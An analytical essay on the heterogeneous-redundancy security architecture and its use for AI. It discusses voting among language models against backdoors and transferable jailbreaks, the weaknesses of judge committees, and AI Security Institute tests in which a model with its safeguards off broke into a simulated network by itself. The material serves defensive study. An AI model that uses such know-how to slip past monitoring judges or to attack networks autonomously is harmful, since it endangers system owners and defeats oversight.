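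Most of this research concerns ordinary mistakes, and attacks may behave differently. If a dishonest supplier hides a backdoor in one model, two models from other suppliers will probably not react to its trigger. Voting could therefore be valuable against backdoors even if it never beats the best single model on ordinary questions. The case for voting is weaker with jailbreaks, since Chen and colleagues note that some carry over from one model to another. This is unsurprising when developers use similar text and safety training. Attackers also search for shared weaknesses, so a 5% overlap in mistakes on ordinary questions does not imply a 5% chance of a successful attack.

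DHR's proponents answer that designers should choose executors that differ from one another. *Defense-enhanced dynamic heterogeneous redundancy architecture based on executor partition* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2021), whose first author is Wu Ting rather than Wu Jiangxing, proposed sorting executors into pools according to how much they differ. The system would choose several pools at random and then draw executors from them. This should make the chosen executors less likely to share weaknesses, if the pools really do have different ones. Such pools are hard to build from language models, because a model's developer and architecture are poor guides to which mistakes it shares with another model.

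A designer can also change the number of votes required. A system that releases an answer only when all three judges consider it safe will let through fewer harmful answers than one that needs two, but will block more safe ones. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 language models to choose thresholds based on how serious each kind of mistake is. Because the models' errors were correlated, some failures still remained however large the committee was.

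### The 100% figure from vehicle tests

Jia and Li (2024), of Purple Mountain Laboratories and Shanghai University, tested a DHR system for connected vehicles using white-box injection, in which testers who know the software insert faults directly into it. In *Security&safety issues and endogenous security for intelligent connected vehicles*, they report that the system suppressed 100% of differential-mode failures, in which the executors disagree.

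The figure leaves out common-mode failures, in which the vote selects a wrong output. For example, testers might insert 1,000 faults. In 900 cases the outputs differ, and the system corrects every one. In the other 100, two of three executors send the same wrong braking command, and the system carries it out. The system has suppressed 100% of differential-mode failures but only 90% of all failures. If there were 500 common-mode failures instead of 100, the figure for differential-mode failures would still be 100%.

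So the vehicle tests are good evidence that the comparison and recovery mechanism worked, but they don't show how often the executors would fail together. To support Wu's reply that sufficiently different executors avoid such failures, testers would have to count joint failures separately, preferably while trying to cause them.

### Comparing free text

Adjudication is simple when every model returns a label. But three chatbots that agree about whether a patient can take two medicines together will still word their answers differently. Requiring identical text would reject almost every good answer, so the adjudicator has to compare meanings. That takes a language model or something equally complicated, with flaws of its own, which undermines Wu's best defence of the adjudicator, that engineers can keep it small enough to verify.

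Answers can also agree only in part. Two of three chatbots may recommend the same dose, but only one of them adds an important warning. The third may give the warning with the wrong dose. The adjudicator then has to decide which differences matter. Taking a majority vote on each sentence could produce an answer that none of the models gave.

Merging answers while the models are still writing them has problems too. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble*, trace many failures to two causes. Models divide text into different fragments, which makes their next-word predictions hard to align, and their expertise varies, so a weak model can make the merged answer wrong.

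Zhang and colleagues reply that a system could convert different outputs into a standard form before comparing them, but say this needs more research. *HeteroGuard* does something similar by having each judge return a single digit, 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. This makes the votes easy to count, but leaves the difficult part to the judges, which look for harm rather than check every fact. The system also counts a malformed reply as a vote for "safe", whereas an adjudicator in Wu's sense should treat it as a sign of trouble.

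Comparing the outputs of several models is more promising for structured actions. If three models each propose a bank payment, ordinary software can check that the account number and the amount match exactly, without having to interpret the models' explanations.

### What several models cost

Three similar large models cost about three times as much per question as one. They can run at the same time, but a system that waits for every answer is as slow as its slowest model. If each model is independently slow on 5% of requests, at least one is slow on 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The operator also has to pay for adjudication, keep spare models ready and retest the combination whenever a supplier updates a model.

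Chen and colleagues answer that small judges can do the first check and leave difficult cases to a stronger model. They say that their committee uses roughly a tenth as many active parameters (the adjustable numbers used in a calculation) as the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. This overstates the saving, because the Qwen model uses only about 22 billion parameters for each fragment of text (the "A22B" in its name), while three judges of 8 billion each use 24 billion. The committee needs far less memory, but not much less computation.

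Proponents can fairly point out that other defences are expensive too. *Artificial Intelligence Resilience* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese review that does not discuss DHR, reports that training a model to resist disturbances can cost more than ten times as much as ordinary training. Some methods add more computation than the original task needs. But a developer pays for training only once per model, whereas running three models adds to the cost of every question. That is hard to justify for a chatbot that answers millions of casual questions, but easier for a system that approves a few large payments a day.

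## AI-driven attacks and the case against patching, 2026

In October 2026 Wu argued that AI-driven attacks were outgrowing conventional defences. If he is right, the cost of running several differently built systems becomes easier to justify. Earlier that year, *Opportunities and challenges of security and safety in AI-empowered ecological construction* (Wu, 2026) discussed the risks of AI products in general, but did not mention patching or attacks that an AI carries out by itself.

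### The January editorial

This two-page editorial appeared on 30 January in *Security and Safety*, the journal that had published his school's papers on AI in 2023 and 2024. "Ecological" in the title refers to the digital ecosystem of interdependent products, companies and users. Wu starts from his older view that protection against attackers is increasingly hard to separate from protection against accidents. He adds that AI is now entering every part of society, and that to spread it without security is to risk "feeding a tiger only to be devoured by it".

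He lists dangers throughout an AI product's life cycle: data leaks, poisoned models, adversarial attacks, untraceable generated content, and robots that make unsafe decisions on their own. He adds that such threats can spread through the ecosystem, a point similar to his colleagues' claim that large models amplify existing flaws.

Wu asks researchers for papers on endogenous security design for AI products, checking the products' quality throughout their lives, tracing what models write, and security standards that work across industries. He promises to reject "conceptual hype" and to favour work on AI's "individual or systemic" security problems. That wording is close to his colleagues' division between individual and common problems, so by 2026 Wu was using a similar distinction in his own name. He reports no experiment in the editorial, which is evidence only of his priorities.

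### The October talk

Wu spoke on 21 October at TechWorld, a conference that the Chinese security company NSFOCUS held in Beijing. The title of his talk contrasted the "art of confrontation" with the "science of construction" (构造的科学). He said that autonomous AI attacks were surpassing the limits of human experts and that AI was changing how attackers find flaws and plan attacks, leaving traditional passive defences struggling.

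中华网's *驭智·HARNESS 以智慧安全重构攻防新秩序* (2026) is the fullest account, but it is the organiser's publicity text. Guo's *邬江兴：AI驱动的智能自主攻击正在超越人类专家能力边界* (2026) and Economic Information Daily's *AI重塑攻防格局 安全行业求解“智能原生”新范式* (2026) use almost the same words about Wu, so the three are effectively one source. None of them gives an attack, model or measurement to support Wu's claim that autonomous AI-driven attacks are surpassing the abilities of human experts.

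In an "art of confrontation", the outcome depends on whether the defender is more skilled than the attacker, whereas a "science of construction" would make it depend on how the system is built, which for Wu means DHR. "Green security" is less clear, because the accounts explain it only as building security into the design and manufacture of digital systems and don't connect it with saving energy. Wu may have had clean manufacturing in mind, where a factory avoids producing pollution instead of treating it afterwards.

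"Security by default in design" (设计默认安全) combines security by design with security by default. A router maker designs for security when it keeps the router's settings page separate from internet traffic. It provides security by default when it ships each router with its own password and with remote access switched off, so the buyer does not have to do anything.

NSFOCUS launched a product concept called "Smart Security 4.0" at the event. The concept makes AI a basic part of security tools, which learn from attacks and run defences around the clock. It includes a loop that finds flaws in a customer's systems, repairs them and verifies the repairs. This is patch-based protection with AI added, so Wu's appearance at the launch does not mean NSFOCUS had adopted his architecture.

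### Are AI attackers better than human experts?

Three weeks after the talk, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether OpenAI's newest model could break into a company network by itself. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers three models. The simulated network, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, who gives these figures:

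| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges.

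The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Without defenders, the model could take noisy steps and not be caught. This matters because breaking in usually takes many steps, and any of them may set off an alarm. If an attacker takes 100 steps and defenders have a 2% chance of noticing each one, the chance of going unnoticed is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

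Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could endanger real systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets", a limit that Zero Energy did not find. Both results can be correct, since a network can follow many good practices and still leave attackers a way in.

The evidence strongly supports Wu's view that autonomous attacks have become capable and cheap. It doesn't establish whether they exceed human experts, because a skilled human team would also solve some of the difficult ranges that a model can solve. A direct test would give both the same network, time and tools. The trend does favour Wu. The institute also estimates the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 this length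 was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with an earlier estimate of eight months. At that rate it would grow nearly sixfold in a year instead of less than threefold, and newer models then beat the projection.

Real attacks in 2026 were less sophisticated. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC said none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

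Safeguards on commercial models will stop some of these attackers. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But many attackers use cheap open models, whose safeguards they can remove.

### Why Wu thinks patching cannot keep up

Patch-based protection means finding flaws or attacks one by one and adding a fix or filter for each. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023) objected to this approach in *内生安全赋能网络弹性的构想、方法与策略*, an earlier paper on cyber resilience (the ability of a system to keep working through an attack and recover from it). They describe the usual goal as reducing the number of problems to zero, which they think is impossible because, as Wu often argues, nobody can eliminate every flaw.

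They also object that engineers mostly test and repair a system after building it, then rely on noticing something abnormal to detect attacks. An unknown kind of attack may not look abnormal. Wu's older objection to add-on defences also applies.

The paper also argues that DHR would make Chinese products less dependent on information about flaws, which companies need in order to patch them. It claims that American export rules of May 2022 and a European disclosure policy were meant to cut China off from this information. In 2026, access to the best tools for finding flaws was restricted. Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws, then offered it to software vendors that joined its Project Glasswing and promised not to release it to the public, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After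 Mythos Test*.

AI strengthens the case against patching by leaving less time to patch. At a Chinese cybersecurity forum in September, Huawei's security chief Yang Xiaoning said that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had shrunk to 1.1 days (Zhao and Qu, 2026, *AI向前，安全必须先行*). If attackers always need 1.1 days and a company installs updates every 30 days, a patch released on a random day waits 15 days on average, which leaves the company exposed for about 14 days per flaw. Under the same assumption, a company that installs updates daily would fix the flaw before attackers could exploit it.

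That example assumes a patch exists when the flaw becomes public. If an attacker's AI finds the flaw first, nobody has written a patch, so installing patches faster does not help. DHR could still block the attack unless the flaw affects enough executors to win the vote.

### Can AI repair flaws faster than attackers use them?

The best reply to Wu is that defenders can use the same AI. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said in November that AI was allowing people to find and fix vulnerabilities "faster than ever". Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports Horne's figures and the agency's reasoning:

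- The Linux kernel project patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in October 2026, and large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update.
- A British government trial, Project DROMOS, used AI on live government systems and found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical.
- The NCSC expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders, who own their systems, can monitor and change them, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour.

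A software maker can also search its code with AI before release, when attackers cannot yet exploit the flaws it finds. This weakens Wu's argument from complexity, which rests partly on engineers being unable to check large programs thoroughly. But the Linux figure does not separate flaws found by AI from those found by people, and a count of repairs does not show how many flaws remain.

Defenders could estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered by comparing separate searches. Suppose one search finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The second search caught 40% of the flaws on the first list. If the searches are independent, it probably caught about 40% of all flaws, which puts the total at about 80 / 0.4 = 200. Together the searches found 140, so about 60 remain. But two similar AI models may miss the same kinds of flaw, so their lists may overlap more than those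 of independent searches. With 70 flaws on both lists, the same calculation gives a total of about 114 and leaves only about four undiscovered, which could make defenders badly overconfident.

Installing patches is a bigger obstacle than writing them. The NCSC says that even state-linked attackers often get in through flaws that already have a patch. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. Software makers were then issuing patches at record rates, and nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. The agency reported its "marked rise" two months later.

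After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A cloud company may be able to patch that quickly, but the operator of a power station cannot install an untested update on a running controller. Wu's argument for structural protection is strongest in such cases. At TechWorld, Xin Yaozhong, a former official of China's national power dispatch centre, said that industrial control left no room for trial and error.

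Even there, DHR would not replace patching, because it does not protect against flaws that the executors share. An AI that can easily search for flaws can also search for shared ones, so the operator would need to patch several different systems and keep them different. But faster patching does little for weaknesses that a large model acquired in training.

### Who would have to act

Little of Wu's proposal is within the power of an ordinary user. A hospital can install an update, but it can't redesign the equipment it buys. Wu, Zou and colleagues therefore direct most of their recommendations at the people who make, approve and insure digital products:

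| Who | What they would do |
|---|---|
| Legislators | Make hardware and software suppliers legally responsible for security, since existing Chinese laws mainly covered the use of networks and data |
| A new or existing regulator | Register, assess and approve digital products before sale |
| Manufacturers | Build security in from the start and ship products with safe settings |
| State testing bodies | Measure products against common standards, including an "endogenous security coefficient" |
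| Insurers | Cover products that meet the standard and compensate for damage |

Operators would decide which parts of a system to protect most heavily. The paper recommends concentrating on important components that are easy to attack, which limits the cost of running duplicates.

These proposals depend on testing. An insurer cannot set a fair premium, and a court cannot easily assign blame, without some agreement on how secure a product should be. The paper proposes the coefficient but gives no formula for it. If products scored higher for having several executors, a DHR system whose executors share many flaws could outscore a simpler and safer product. The coefficient would therefore have to reflect how often the executors fail together. Approval before sale could also burden small companies, which is partly why the paper suggests market incentives.

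Governments outside China have also moved to give manufacturers more of the responsibility for security, as Wu advocates. In 2023 the United States and several allies published joint guidance on products that are secure by design and by default, and an American strategy that year proposed moving liability to suppliers. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, sets mandatory requirements for connected products, and the British government announced in late 2026 that it would consult on liability for insecure ones. These policies do not rely on Wu's architecture, and the European act requires manufacturers to keep supplying security updates. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, wrote in 2025 that engineers already knew how to build secure products but companies lacked the commercial incentive to do so.
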